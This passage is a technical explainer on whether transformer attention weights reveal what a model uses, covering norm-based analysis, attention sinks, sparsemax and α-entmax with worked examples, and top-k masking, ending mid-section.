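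Value vectors differ in length, so in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020), Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured the length, or norm, of each weighted vector after the head's output matrix had transformed it. They call this *norm-based analysis*.

They applied it to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In a typical head, the standard deviation of the vector lengths was 22% of their average, but in the most variable head the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. In that head, a token with a weight of 0.05 and the longest vector would contribute about as much as a token with a weight of 0.66 and the shortest vector.

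An input's weight and the length of its vector often offset each other. BERT's input format places a separator token after each passage, and many heads give it a very large weight. But its vectors tend to be short when its weight is large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little. Common words also tend to have shorter vectors than rare ones. The rank correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 between its rarity and its weight. BERT therefore discounts common words, which a map of the weights doesn't show.

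Kobayashi and colleagues also tested translation, where attention heat maps started. They trained a German-to-English model and matched each English word to a German one in two ways, by the largest weight and by the longest weighted vector. Using the vectors lowered the alignment error in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. People made the reference alignments, so this result partly measures plausibility. The case for including the values doesn't depend on it, because attention multiplies each weight by a value.

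Length is still an incomplete guide to influence, because two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel. Kobayashi and colleagues allow for this when they combine several heads, by adding up an item's weighted vectors across the heads before measuring the length of the total. The same precaution makes sense for a tail of small weights, because 1,000 short vectors may add up to a long one or to almost nothing. A related method, the "effective attention" of Brunner and colleagues, removes the weights that have no effect on the output. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that it treats a weight's effect as all or nothing, and that how well it works depends on the length of the input.

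For the items that sparse attention keeps, the weights are no better a guide to contributions than softmax weights are. An item with a weight of exactly zero contributes nothing, because zero times any vector is zero. If the weight is 0.0004, the reader also needs to know the value vector to tell whether the contribution is negligible.

### Paths through several layers

So far we have considered a single head, but in a deeper model information can take many routes from an input to an output. Treviso and colleagues describe a head as a graph with one link for each positive weight between a query and a key. Under softmax, the graph links every query to every key, except where a mask removes a link.

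Suppose a model with three layers and two heads per layer reads "The soup was cold" without a causal mask. Information from "The" can reach the final vector for "cold" through any of the four positions after the first layer and any of the four after the second, which makes 16 routes. Each of the three layers can use either head, so there are 16 × 8 = 128 paths. Residual connections raise the total to 182. A causal mask cuts the 128 attention paths to 80.

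A model with L layers, h heads per layer and n tokens has hᴸ × nᴸ⁻¹ attention paths from each input to each output position. For a model of BERT's size and a text of 128 tokens, that is more than 10³⁶ paths, too many for anyone to inspect, and every softmax weight along them is positive.

The number of paths exaggerates the problem, because most paths carry very little. Multiplying the weights along a path gives its share of the total, and three weights of 0.05 multiply to 0.000125. But the share lost by ignoring small weights grows with each layer. Suppose the top few items hold 90% of the weight for every query in every head. Paths that run only through top items then hold 73% of the weight after three layers (0.9³) and 28% after twelve. These figures are rough, because residual connections reduce the loss and the values also matter. A reader who follows the strongest links through a deep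 model could still miss much of what reached the output, even if each heat map looked nearly complete.

Exact zeros reduce the number of paths, but they don't keep inputs separate for many layers. If each of 12 heads gives weight to only two items, a position can draw on up to 24 items in one layer and, through them, up to 576 in two, which is more than a 128-token text contains. The actual number depends on how often the heads select the same items.

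### Attention sinks

Many heads put large weights on the first token of a text. These weights, called attention sinks, can also mislead a reader. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the sum-to-one rule as a widely discussed explanation for them.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token's weight averaged more than 0.3. On 64-token texts, 77% of the heads in GPT2-XL and 99% of those in LLaMA3-8B met this definition. The figure for LLaMA3-8B was still 91% when the text consisted of random tokens, so the weight on the first token evidently has little to do with what the text means. (The threshold of 0.3 is another arbitrary cut-off. Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best one.)

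In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens, so a head can give that token a large weight and add very little to the output. Kobayashi and colleagues found that BERT's separator token also gets large weights but adds little to the output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) also describes the first token as absorbing surplus weight that contributes little meaning.

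*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. One such task is to return the average of the preceding tokens' vectors at a trigger token, and zero at every other position. The first token is a start marker with no content. Any single-layer softmax model that performs the task accurately enough must, with high probability, put nearly all its attention weight on the start marker at every position without a trigger.

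The proof is by contradiction. If the model put a substantial share of its weight on ordinary tokens at those positions, their values would have to be close to zero to keep the output at zero. But then the model couldn't return their average when the trigger appeared. The start marker is the only token whose value can be zero without losing information needed later.

For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only that a sink must appear in some layer at some position. One of his trained models had four layers with four heads each, and at least one head had no sink while others did.

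Sparse attention can produce this too, since a head whose weights sum to one can't give every token zero weight, whether it is dense or sparse. Ran-Milo's proof extends to sparsemax and to any other mechanism in which the weights always sum to at least some positive constant and adding an item never raises another item's weight.

Experiments suggest the same. Gu and colleagues trained small language models with different weighting functions, including the sigmoid, which turns each score separately into a number between 0 and 1. Sigmoid weights are all positive, but they don't have to sum to one unless the designer adds a normalising step. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, built a large model in which each query selects a few blocks of text and gives every token outside them a weight of zero. Softmax then normalises the weights within the selected blocks. *Softpick*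 (2025) tests a modified softmax that can give zeros and whose weights need not sum to one. Ran-Milo tested ReLU attention, which replaces negative scores with zero and also drops the sum-to-one rule.

| | Weights sum to one | Weights need not sum to one |
|---|---|---|
| **Dense** | Softmax: sinks in 18.18% of heads; normalised sigmoid: 30.24% (Gu and colleagues) | Sigmoid without normalisation: 0.44% (Gu and colleagues) |
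| **Sparse** | Block selection with softmax: a substantial weight on the first token in all 16 heads shown (Lai and colleagues) | ReLU: no sinks in small models (Ran-Milo); modified softmax: 0% of heads (*Softpick*) |

The models differ in size and training, so the percentages aren't comparable across cells. Still, sinks appear in both cells of the left column and are absent or rare in the right column.

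*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2023 Miller proposed adding a constant to softmax's denominator, which keeps every weight positive but lets the total fall below 1. If four items all score −5, ordinary softmax gives each of them 0.25. With 1 added to the denominator, each gets about 0.0066 and the total is 0.026, so the head contributes very little.

The sum-to-one rule probably doesn't fully explain attention sinks. Lai and colleagues tried giving each head an extra learnable score to absorb surplus weight. This worked in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks serve to prevent over-mixing, in which tokens exchange so much information that they become hard to tell apart. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) derives sinks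 from how softmax weights change during training. Both accounts are compatible with the sum-to-one rule, because a model could use surplus weight to limit mixing.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a version trained further to make its attention sparse. The original put a large share of its weight on the start token throughout its later layers, but in the sparse version that share was about zero from layer 5 onwards. This result is harder to reconcile with the sum-to-one account, though it fits if the sparse heads' weights can sum to less than one or if the heads can put the surplus elsewhere.

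Sinks mislead readers in two ways. The map highlights a token that contributes almost nothing, and correcting for this can make the small remaining weights look important. Suppose a head gives 0.95 to the start token, 0.03 to "soup" and 0.02 to the remaining words together. If the reader removes the start token and rescales, "soup" gets 60% of the weight, and a head that was nearly off appears to have a clear focus.

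Liu, Yiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capacity-Controlled Global Attention for Graph Transformers* that a graph has no natural equivalent of the first token, so surplus attention weight spreads over unrelated nodes. They add a learned gate that can shrink a head's output towards zero without changing its softmax weights. A heat map of those weights would look the same whether the gate was open or nearly closed.

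### Reading only the top few

The simplest objection to the second premise is that a reader can sort the weights and look at only the first few. If those hold 99% of the weight, the identity above limits the error to 1% of the distance between the two means. The BERT head that needed only 1.1 tokens on average can be explained as briefly as a sparse head, and its remaining positive weights would hardly distract a reader.

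There is some reason to expect such heads. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* finds that, in the simplified setting it analyses, training drives softmax weights towards a *one-hot* pattern, in which a single item has all the weight. Lai and colleagues saw the entropy of attention drop rapidly in the first few hundred steps of training a 10-billion-parameter model, then partly recover.

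Large models can also work well without most of the tail. Lai and colleagues' main model, with 109 billion parameters, performed about as well as one with full attention, although each query attended to at most 2,048 tokens per group of heads. But they trained it under that restriction, so the result doesn't show that the tail contributes nothing in an ordinary softmax model.

The objection holds for heads with light tails, but many BERT heads have heavy ones. It also assumes that the item with the largest weight is informative. In LLaMA3-8B, nearly every head gives the first token a large weight on average, so sorting by weight will often put this attention sink first. You can't tell from low entropy whether a head is attending to the one relevant word or is inactive and attending to a sink.

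Most of these misreadings can be avoided without changing the model. A reader with access to the value vectors can list the few items whose weighted vectors are longest, then report the total weight and summed contribution of the rest. This accounts exactly for one head's output, however dense the weights are. It doesn't separate the items the head used from those it left out, because softmax gives every unmasked item some weight.

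## How sparsemax and α-entmax produce exact zeros

The third premise is that other mechanisms, such as sparsemax and α-entmax, give some items a weight of exactly zero. As with softmax, their weights sum to one, and they solve the same optimisation problem but with a different entropy. For example, softmax turns attention scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 and −1.0 into weights of about 0.45, 0.30, 0.18 and 0.06.

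### Sparsemax

A list of four scores is a point in the same space as a list of four weights, but it usually lies outside the probability simplex. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed using the point on the simplex closest to the scores, which is their *Euclidean projection*. In symbols, sparsemax(z) is the point p on the simplex that minimises

Σ (pᵢ − zᵢ)².

The closest point is often on an edge or at a corner of the simplex, where some of the weights are zero.

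The solution has a simple form. Sparsemax subtracts the same number τ, the *threshold*, from every score and replaces negative results with zero:

pᵢ = max(zᵢ − τ, 0).

Only one value of τ makes the weights sum to one. To find it:

1. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Find the largest k for which 1 + k × (the k-th score) is greater than the sum of the k highest scores.
3. Subtract 1 from that sum and divide by k. The result is τ.

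| k | k-th score | 1 + k × score | Sum of the k highest scores | Test passed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 1.6 | yes |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | no |
| 4 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 0.7 | no |

Here k is 2, so τ is (1.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3 and the weights are 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. The test in step 2 checks whether the k-th item would have a positive weight if the top k items shared all the weight. With three items, τ would be 0.7/3, or about 0.23, which is more than the third score of 0.1, so the third item can't be in the support.

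Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax attention on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It performed about as well as softmax, with more compact attention. They also suggested that sparsemax could make a model more interpretable by identifying which variables are potentially relevant to a decision. That suggestion is already close to the fourth premise, but similar accuracy is not evidence for the premise.

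### From sparsemax to α-entmax

Expanding the square shows how sparsemax is related to softmax:

Σ (pᵢ − zᵢ)² = Σ pᵢ² − 2 Σ pᵢzᵢ + Σ zᵢ².

The last term doesn't depend on p, so minimising the distance is the same as maximising

Σ pᵢzᵢ + ½(1 − Σ pᵢ²).

The first term is the expected score, as in softmax's problem. The second is the *Gini entropy*, which replaces Shannon entropy as the measure of how spread out the weights are.

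Peters, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, brought α-entmax, which connects the two functions, into attention. It uses *Tsallis entropy*, a family with one adjustable number α:

H_α(p) = Σ (pᵢ − pᵢ^α) / (α(α − 1)), for α > 1.

α-entmax returns the weights p that maximise Σ pᵢzᵢ + H_α(p). The entropy H_α becomes Shannon entropy as α approaches 1 and is Gini entropy at α = 2, so α-entmax equals softmax at α = 1 and sparsemax at α = 2. Blondel and colleagues note that as α grows without limit, the entropy vanishes and all the weight goes to the top-scoring items.

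Zeros become possible because the slope of this entropy is finite at zero. For one item with weight p, the slope is

(1 − αp^(α−1)) / (α(α − 1)).

At p = 0 this equals 1/(α(α − 1)), which is 0.5 for sparsemax and about 1.33 for α = 1.5. For Shannon entropy it is infinite. In the earlier example, where two items score 5 and 0, moving 0.001 of the weight to the second item lowers the expected score by 0.005. Shannon entropy rises enough to make up for that, but Gini entropy, which sparsemax uses, rises by only about 0.001, so sparsemax gives the second item no weight.

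The general solution comes from the same calculation as for softmax, with one extra case. If an item has a positive weight, the derivative of the objective must be zero:

zᵢ + (1 − αpᵢ^(α−1)) / (α(α − 1)) − λ = 0,

where λ is again the multiplier for the condition that the weights sum to one. Multiplying by α − 1 and collecting the constants into a single number τ gives

pᵢ^(α−1) = (α − 1)zᵢ − τ.

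If the right-hand side is zero or negative, no positive weight satisfies the equation, and giving the item any weight would lower the objective. Its weight is then zero. Both cases fit into one formula:

pᵢ = max((α − 1)zᵢ − τ, 0)^(1/(α−1)).

At α = 2 the exponent is 1 and the formula is sparsemax. At α = 1.5 the exponent is 2, so the weights are squares, and finding τ means solving a quadratic equation. Peters and colleagues do this exactly. They halve the scores, take the k highest, and compute their mean M and the sum S of their squared distances from the mean. The candidate threshold is

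τ = M − √((1 − S)/k).

The right k is the one for which the candidate lies between the k-th halved score and the next one down. In the example the halved scores are 0.5, 0.3, 0.05 and −0.5:

| k | Candidate τ | Next halved score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | next item is above τ, so continue |
| 2 | −0.3 | 0.05 | next item is above τ, so continue |
| 3 | −0.264 | −0.5 | next item is below τ, so stop |

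Subtracting −0.264 from the first three halved scores and squaring the results gives weights of about 0.58, 0.32 and 0.10, and the fourth item gets a weight of zero.

Most other values of α need a numerical search. Peters and colleagues use bisection, which starts from an interval that must contain τ and repeatedly halves it. For α = 1.5 and these scores, the interval runs from −0.5 to 0. At its midpoint, −0.25, the weights sum to 0.955, so τ must be lower. At −0.375 they sum to 1.40, so τ must be higher, and further steps converge to −0.264.

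### When an item is certain to get zero

The formula guarantees a zero for any item that scores far enough below the top. No weight can exceed 1, so for the top-scoring item (α − 1)z_max − τ is at most 1. Therefore

τ ≥ (α − 1)z_max − 1.

If an item's score is at least 1/(α − 1) below the top score, multiplying by α − 1 shows that (α − 1)zᵢ is at most (α − 1)z_max − 1. That is at most τ, so the item's weight is zero, however many other items there are.

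| α | Gap that guarantees a weight of zero |
|---|---|
| 1 (softmax) | none |
| 1.1 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 (sparsemax) | 1 |

In the example, the fourth item scores exactly 2 below the first, so 1.5-entmax must exclude it. Sparsemax also excludes the third item, which is only 0.9 below the top. An item can get zero without the guarantee, because the actual cutoff depends on how much weight the top item has. Rearranging the formula shows that an item gets zero exactly when its gap from the top is at least

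p_max^(α−1) / (α − 1),

where p_max is the top item's weight. For these scores the cutoff is a gap of 0.7 under sparsemax and about 1.53 under 1.5-entmax.

Whether an item gets zero weight can therefore depend on the other items' scores. Removing the second item leaves scores of 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, for which sparsemax gives weights of 0.95, 0.05 and 0. The item that scores 0.1 now gets a nonzero weight, although neither its score nor the top score has changed.

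The same gap appears when these functions are used to choose a model's output. Peters and colleagues train with a matching loss, a measure of error that is exactly zero once the correct answer's score exceeds every other score by at least 1/(α − 1). Blondel and colleagues connect this *separation margin* to the finite slope of the entropy. *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses* (2025) uses the two-class version of the result, in which a margin exists exactly when the entropy term has a finite slope everywhere from 0 to 1, including the endpoints.

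### Why a zero is partly a design choice

With the four scores fixed, the value of α determines how many items have any weight:

| α | Items with a positive weight |
|---|---|
| 1 to about 1.40 | all four |
| about 1.40 to 1.81 | the first three |
| about 1.81 to 3.5 | the first two |
| 3.5 and above | only the first |

A report based on 1.5-entmax would list three inputs, and one based on sparsemax would list two. The scores give no basis for calling either list more correct.

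The scale of the scores matters as much. Here are the weights when all four scores are halved or doubled:

| Scores | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | 0.35, 0.29, 0.23, 0.13 | 0.45, 0.32, 0.20, 0.03 | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10, 0 |
| As given | 0.45, 0.30, 0.18, 0.06 | 0.58, 0.32, 0.10, 0 | 0.70, 0.30, 0, 0 |
| Doubled | 0.61, 0.28, 0.10, 0.01 | 0.77, 0.23, 0, 0 | 0.90, 0.10, 0, 0 |

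Sparsemax produces no zeros if the scores are close enough together. Multiplying the example scores by 0.2, for instance, gives weights of 0.415, 0.335, 0.235 and 0.015. Martins and Astudillo also show that sparsemax, unlike softmax, can put all its weight on a single top item at a temperature above zero. In the example, this happens when the scores are multiplied by 2.5, which widens the gap between the top two to 1.

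The designer sets part of this scale. For example, Vaswani and colleagues divide the scores by the square root of the key length, which makes every score in their model eight times smaller. The rest is learned in training, and Correia and colleagues point out that, for any α above 1, a model can learn to rescale its scores to make its attention sparser or denser. A trained model's zeros are not arbitrary, because the model learned its scores with that weighting function in place. But a similar model trained with a different α could exclude different inputs.

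Position can also determine which tokens get zero weight. Some models use ALiBi, which lowers a token's score in proportion to its distance from the current position. Vasylenko and colleagues note that under α-entmax this produces a cutoff beyond which tokens get exactly zero. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 per position and all the tokens match the query equally well. With α = 1.5, every token 20 or more positions back must get zero, because its score is at least 2 below the current token's. These zeros result from distance alone, so they are not evidence that the words are irrelevant.

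### Training through the zeros

The *Jacobian* is the table of rates at which each weight changes with each score. Peters and colleagues derive it for the whole α-entmax family. Let sᵢ = pᵢ^(2−α) for items in the support and 0 for the others, and let s̄ be the sum of all the sᵢ. Raising item i's score changes its own weight at the rate sᵢ − sᵢ²/s̄ and another item j's weight at the rate −sᵢsⱼ/s̄.

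At α = 1, sᵢ is just the weight, which gives the softmax rates. At α = 2, sᵢ is 1 for every item in the support. In the example, each item's own weight responds to its score at these rates:

| Score | Softmax | 1.5-entmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −1.0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the sparse functions respond more strongly than softmax for items in the support. An excluded item has a rate of zero, and its value gets no training signal either, because multiplying the value by zero removes it from the output. If sparsemax wrongly excludes the third item, raising its score from 0.1 to 0.2 makes no difference, because the score has to pass 0.3 before the item gets any weight.

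The item can also return if training lowers the scores of its competitors, which lowers the threshold. If the second score falls below 0.2, the third item re-enters the support even though its score hasn't changed. But if one item has all the weight, every entry of the Jacobian is zero, so that example provides no gradient for any of the head's scores at that position.

Sparsemax is also limited because its Jacobian depends only on which items get nonzero weight, so it is the same for weights of 0.99, 0.01 and 0 as for 0.5, 0.5 and 0. For α between 1 and 2, the Jacobian of α-entmax also depends on the size of the weights, and Peters and colleagues suggest that this may make the training signal more informative.

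Peters and colleagues tested the functions on translation with recurrent networks. On German-to-English validation data, softmax gave nonzero weight to an average of 24.25 source tokens, 1.5-entmax to 5.55 and sparsemax to 3.75. The 1.5-entmax models also translated best in all six language directions. Most of that improvement probably didn't come from attention, though, because these models also used 1.5-entmax to choose output words. When they varied α in the attention alone, sparser attention improved accuracy only very slightly.

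### Learning α

Correia and colleagues gave each head a trainable number a and set α = 1 + sigmoid(a), so that each head learns its own α. The sigmoid always lies between 0 and 1, so α stays between 1 (softmax) and 2 (sparsemax). In a transformer with 144 heads, this adds only 144 numbers to learn.

Training a then requires the rate at which each weight changes with α. Ordinary automatic differentiation can't easily supply it, because α-entmax is defined as the solution to an optimisation problem. Correia and colleagues derived a formula by differentiating the conditions that the solution has to satisfy. For α above 1, the rate for an item in the support is

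(pᵢ − qᵢ)/(α − 1)² + (hᵢ − qᵢ Σ hⱼ)/(α − 1),

where qᵢ = sᵢ/s̄ and hᵢ = −pᵢ log pᵢ. For the four example scores at α = 1.5, the rates are about 0.26, 0.00, −0.26 and 0. Raising α to 1.6 therefore moves nearly 0.03 of the weight from the third item to the first, and hardly affects the second. Training raises or lowers α according to whether such shifts reduce the model's error.

When α is learned, the designer no longer chooses its value but still sets the permitted range. The resulting zeros don't explain the model any better, because training selects α for accurate translation, not to make the model easier to understand. In the translation experiments, some heads learned to be almost entirely dense. Correia and colleagues say they analyse how heads behave rather than explain predictions.

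### Long inputs

Recent experiments with α-entmax mostly measure accuracy and speed. They can show that models work well with exact zeros, but none is by itself evidence that the zeros improve explanations.

Softmax weights disperse as items are added, so long inputs are a natural test for α-entmax. Vasylenko and colleagues prove that α-entmax can avoid this dispersion. If a new item scores below the threshold, it gets zero weight and every existing weight stays unchanged. In the earlier example, where one item scores 5 and the rest score 0, 1.5-entmax gives the first item a weight of 1 whether there are 10 items or 100,000.

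Their entropy result depends on the size of the support. Weights spread over s of the n items have an entropy of at most log s. If s grows no faster than n^β for some β below 1, the entropy divided by log n can't exceed β in the limit. If the support has 100 of 10,000 items, the ratio is at most 0.5. But the support doesn't have to stay small. If all the scores are equal, α-entmax gives every item a weight of 1/n, just as softmax does.

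Even when the top item's lead is too small to exclude the others, its weight has a lower limit. It follows from the formula for the weights that an item scoring g above all others gets a weight of at least ((α − 1)g)^(1/(α−1)). With α = 1.5 and a lead of 1, this minimum is 0.25 for any number of items. Softmax would give the same item a weight of about 0.00003 among 100,000 others that all score 1 lower.

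α-entmax can also exclude too much. The gap between the highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of items. For independent scores from a normal distribution, it grows roughly like the square root of log n. With α fixed, more and more items then fall below the cutoff, including some that the model may need. Vasylenko and colleagues therefore proposed *adaptive-scalable entmax*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, which multiplies the scores by

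δ + β(log n)^γ

before applying α-entmax. In their experiments δ is 1, and each head computes β and γ from the token that is doing the attending. A positive γ sharpens attention as the input grows, and a negative γ softens it.

One of their tests was associative recall, in which a model sees many pairs of keys and values and has to return the values for particular keys. They trained small models on 64 tokens and tested them on up to 65,536:

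| Method | 64 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 100.0% | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 99.9% | 98.3% | 26.7% |
| 1.5-entmax | 100.0% | 92.7% | 9.3% |
| Adaptive-scalable entmax | 100.0% | 99.6% | 95.3% |

Exact zeros were not enough on their own. Plain 1.5-entmax did worse than softmax at 4,096 tokens and at 16,384 (66.8% against 80.2%). Scaling softmax by log n wasn't enough either. Combining zeros with scaling worked far better than either alone, but the two scaling rules differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the zeros. The advantage also varied by task. Scalable-Softmax was better than the combination at copying sequences 64 times the training length (95.8% against 86.6%), and no method could sort sequences eight times the training length.

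Vasylenko and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models with 420 million parameters, trained on texts of 2,048 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, adaptive-scalable entmax retrieved a hidden passkey 97.4% of the time, compared with 75.2% for Scalable-Softmax, 1.2% for plain entmax and 0.8% for softmax. On a harder retrieval task at 8,000 tokens, it scored only 25.4%, which was still the best result.

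### Replacing softmax in a trained model

The models above were trained with α-entmax. In *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP*, Zohra, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead replaced softmax in CLIP without retraining the model. CLIP matches whole images to captions, but is much worse at identifying the object in each part of an image. They suspected that softmax was part of the cause, because it makes every image patch mix in some information from every other patch.

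One experiment used α-entmax with a mild α of 1.2 in the last layer of CLIP's image encoder. Its score, from 0 to 100, measured how well the regions CLIP labelled overlapped with the true ones on Pascal VOC, a standard set of labelled images. In the smaller of two CLIP models, α-entmax raised the score from 13.35 to 23.25. A variant that computes attention scores by comparing the patches' value vectors with one another scored 45.27 with softmax but 42.52 with α-entmax. Its attention was already concentrated on relevant patches, so the cutoff evidently removed useful information. In the larger model, where attention was more diffuse, α-entmax raised the same variant's score from 24.55 to 30.92.

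Two controls help explain the gain. At a lower image resolution, the smaller model scored 13.44 with standard softmax attention. Randomly removing as many entries as α-entmax does gave 13.38, so it matters which entries are removed. Halving the softmax temperature, which sharpens the weights without producing zeros, raised the score to 19.41, compared with 21.75 for α-entmax. Sharpening alone therefore achieved about 70% of the improvement. Zohra and colleagues tabulate results for only this temperature, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap further.

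They also found that α-entmax usually moved attention towards patches that people had labelled as the same class. This closer agreement with human labels is evidence more of a heat map's plausibility than of its faithfulness.

### The cost of finding the threshold

α-entmax has been slower than softmax mainly because of the threshold. Softmax needs only a sum of exponentials, which a program can accumulate as it reads the scores. To find τ, a program usually has to go through the scores several times. Gonçalves, Pitorro and colleagues (2026), in *ADASPLASH-2*, reduced this work with a histogram. They multiply the scores by α − 1 and shift them so that the highest is 1. By the guarantee above, anything at or below 0 must get zero weight, so the program can ignore it. It counts the remaining scores in eight equal bins, which is enough to place τ within an eighth of its true value, and one or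 two further steps usually complete the search.

The program then skips blocks of the attention grid in which every weight is zero. A block covers 64 queries and 64 keys, so scattered zeros save no time. When more than about 60% of the blocks were empty, a training step took no longer than with softmax in FlashAttention-2. When nearly all were empty, the step was more than twice as fast. The savings come mainly from the backward pass, which computes the training signal, because the forward pass still has to find the threshold. Gonçalves and colleagues tested only one type of graphics card and didn't compare their program with FlashAttention-3, which is designed for newer hardware.

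They also trained language models with a billion parameters, using two ways of representing position. RoPE, a widely used method, rotates the queries and keys according to their positions. NAPE gives half the heads an ALiBi distance penalty and the other half no position information. The average benchmark scores were:

| Position method | Benchmark | Softmax | 1.5-entmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | Short texts | 52.5 | 51.2 |
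| RoPE | Texts of 32,000 tokens | 27.3 | 23.4 |
| NAPE | Short texts | 53.0 | 53.1 |
| NAPE | Texts of 32,000 tokens | 36.8 | 39.4 |

With NAPE, α-entmax matched softmax on short texts and did better on long ones, but with RoPE it did worse on both. Replacing softmax can therefore hurt performance, and how much it does can depend partly on the positional encoding, which is separate from the weighting function.

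Faster training doesn't make text generation faster. For each new token, the model normally has to read the stored keys of all earlier tokens to determine which ones get zero weight. In the tests in *EntmaxKV*, full α-entmax attention took about twice as long as softmax on an input of a million tokens. The paper's method divides the stored keys into pages and keeps a short statistical summary of each. It estimates the threshold from these summaries, then loads only the pages likely to contain a token above it.

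If those pages include the whole support, the output is exactly the same as with full α-entmax attention. The skipped tokens all had zero weight, so the old threshold still makes the remaining weights sum to one. Softmax has no equivalent shortcut, because it gives every token some weight, which is lost if the token is skipped. At a million tokens, the selective method was 2.88 times as fast as full softmax attention and 5.5 times as fast as full α-entmax attention.

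The summaries only estimate which pages matter, so the method can miss part of the support. This did little harm in tests on a billion-parameter model. Compared with full α-entmax attention, the average score on the long-text benchmark fell from 56.1 to 55.2 at 4,000 tokens and rose from 38.5 to 41.2 at 32,000. Restricting a softmax model to its 1,024 most promising tokens lowered its score from 34.7 to 8.8 at 32,000 tokens.

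## Top-k masking and other ways to remove the tail

Under α-entmax, the scores determine how many items get any weight. Top-k masking fixes that number in advance:

1. Rank the items by score.
2. Keep the k highest scores and set the rest to minus infinity.
3. Apply softmax.

With k = 2, the scores 1.0, 0.6, 0.1 and −1.0 give weights of 0.60, 0.40, 0 and 0. Ordinary softmax gives the last two items 0.18 and 0.06. Masking redistributes that weight to the first two in proportion to their softmax weights. Sparsemax keeps the same two items but gives them 0.70 and 0.30, because it subtracts a threshold from the scores instead of rescaling the weights.

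### Trimming the map or changing the model

A reader can apply this mask to the heat map of an ordinary softmax model, or a designer can build it into the model, and the resulting maps may look identical.

In the soup example, the head's output was 2.071, of which "The" and "was" contributed 0.206. Trimming the attention map to the top two weights, "soup" and "cold", doesn't change that output. If the model itself applies the mask, "soup" gets a weight of 0.73 and "cold" 0.27, and the head passes 2.117 to the later layers instead. The tail error from the earlier section therefore applies to the trimmed map but not to the masked model, where "The" and "was" contribute nothing to this head's output.

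A top-k mask usually can't just be added to a finished model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports that imposing a hard top-k limit directly on a trained model breaks its performance. Training with a mask avoids this, but it also changes the attention. In *SpargeAttention2*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a video-generation model with sparse attention. Before fine-tuning, they could drop 51.3% of the positions and still keep 60% of the attention weight; afterwards they could drop 56.9%. So the masked model's attention map doesn't reliably show what the original dense model did.

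### What a fixed k gets wrong

A fixed k keeps the same number of items whether one matters or many do. The table compares it with sparsemax and with *top-p* selection, which keeps the smallest set of items that holds a given share of the softmax weight, here 80%:

| Scores | Top-2 | Top-p at 80% | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 0.6, 0.1, −1.0 | 0.60, 0.40, 0, 0 | 0.48, 0.32, 0.20, 0 | 0.70, 0.30, 0, 0 |
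| 3.0, 0.6, 0.1, −1.0 | 0.92, 0.08, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.52, 0.48, 0, 0 | 0.29, 0.26, 0.24, 0.21 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |

In the second row, one item far outweighs the others, but top-2 still keeps a second. In the third row, the four items are nearly equal, and top-2 drops two that together held 45% of the softmax weight. Someone reading the top-2 column would see two relevant items in every row.

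*Twilight* (2025) finds both flat and peaked attention in real language models and proposes top-p selection for this reason. But top-p has a weakness of its own, which is attention sinks. If a sink holds 0.6 of the weight and the next items hold 0.2 and 0.1, a 60% target keeps the sink alone. Zhang and colleagues compared the rules on two attention maps from a video model, with each rule keeping the same number of weights. These are the relative errors in the output:

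| Attention | Top-k | Top-p | Items chosen by either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform | 0.415 | 0.373 | 0.371 |
| Highly skewed | 0.166 | 0.216 | 0.167 |

Two maps are weak evidence of how often each failure occurs. *Double-P* (2026) gives a better idea of how much attention varies. Practical top-p methods typically shortlist a fixed number of tokens before adding up the weights, and with the recommended shortlist, 91.9% of samples fell short of the target share. Fixing the number of tokens can still have little effect on accuracy. *SeerAttention-R* (2025) compares a score threshold with a fixed token budget on competition mathematics problems, and the threshold has a slight accuracy advantage when few tokens remain.

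Keeping a fixed number of edges per query is a more serious problem for someone trying to understand a model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* uses learned on-off gates instead, and its version of GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges. That is far less than one edge per query on average, so even k = 1 would have forced most queries to keep an edge that the gates removed.

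### The top k items may not be the best k

Suppose k is right and the reader knows exactly how important each item is. Taking the k most important items can still give a misleading set, as Mirzanejad (2026), in *When Exact Token Importance Is Not Enough*, shows with one attention head and four items:

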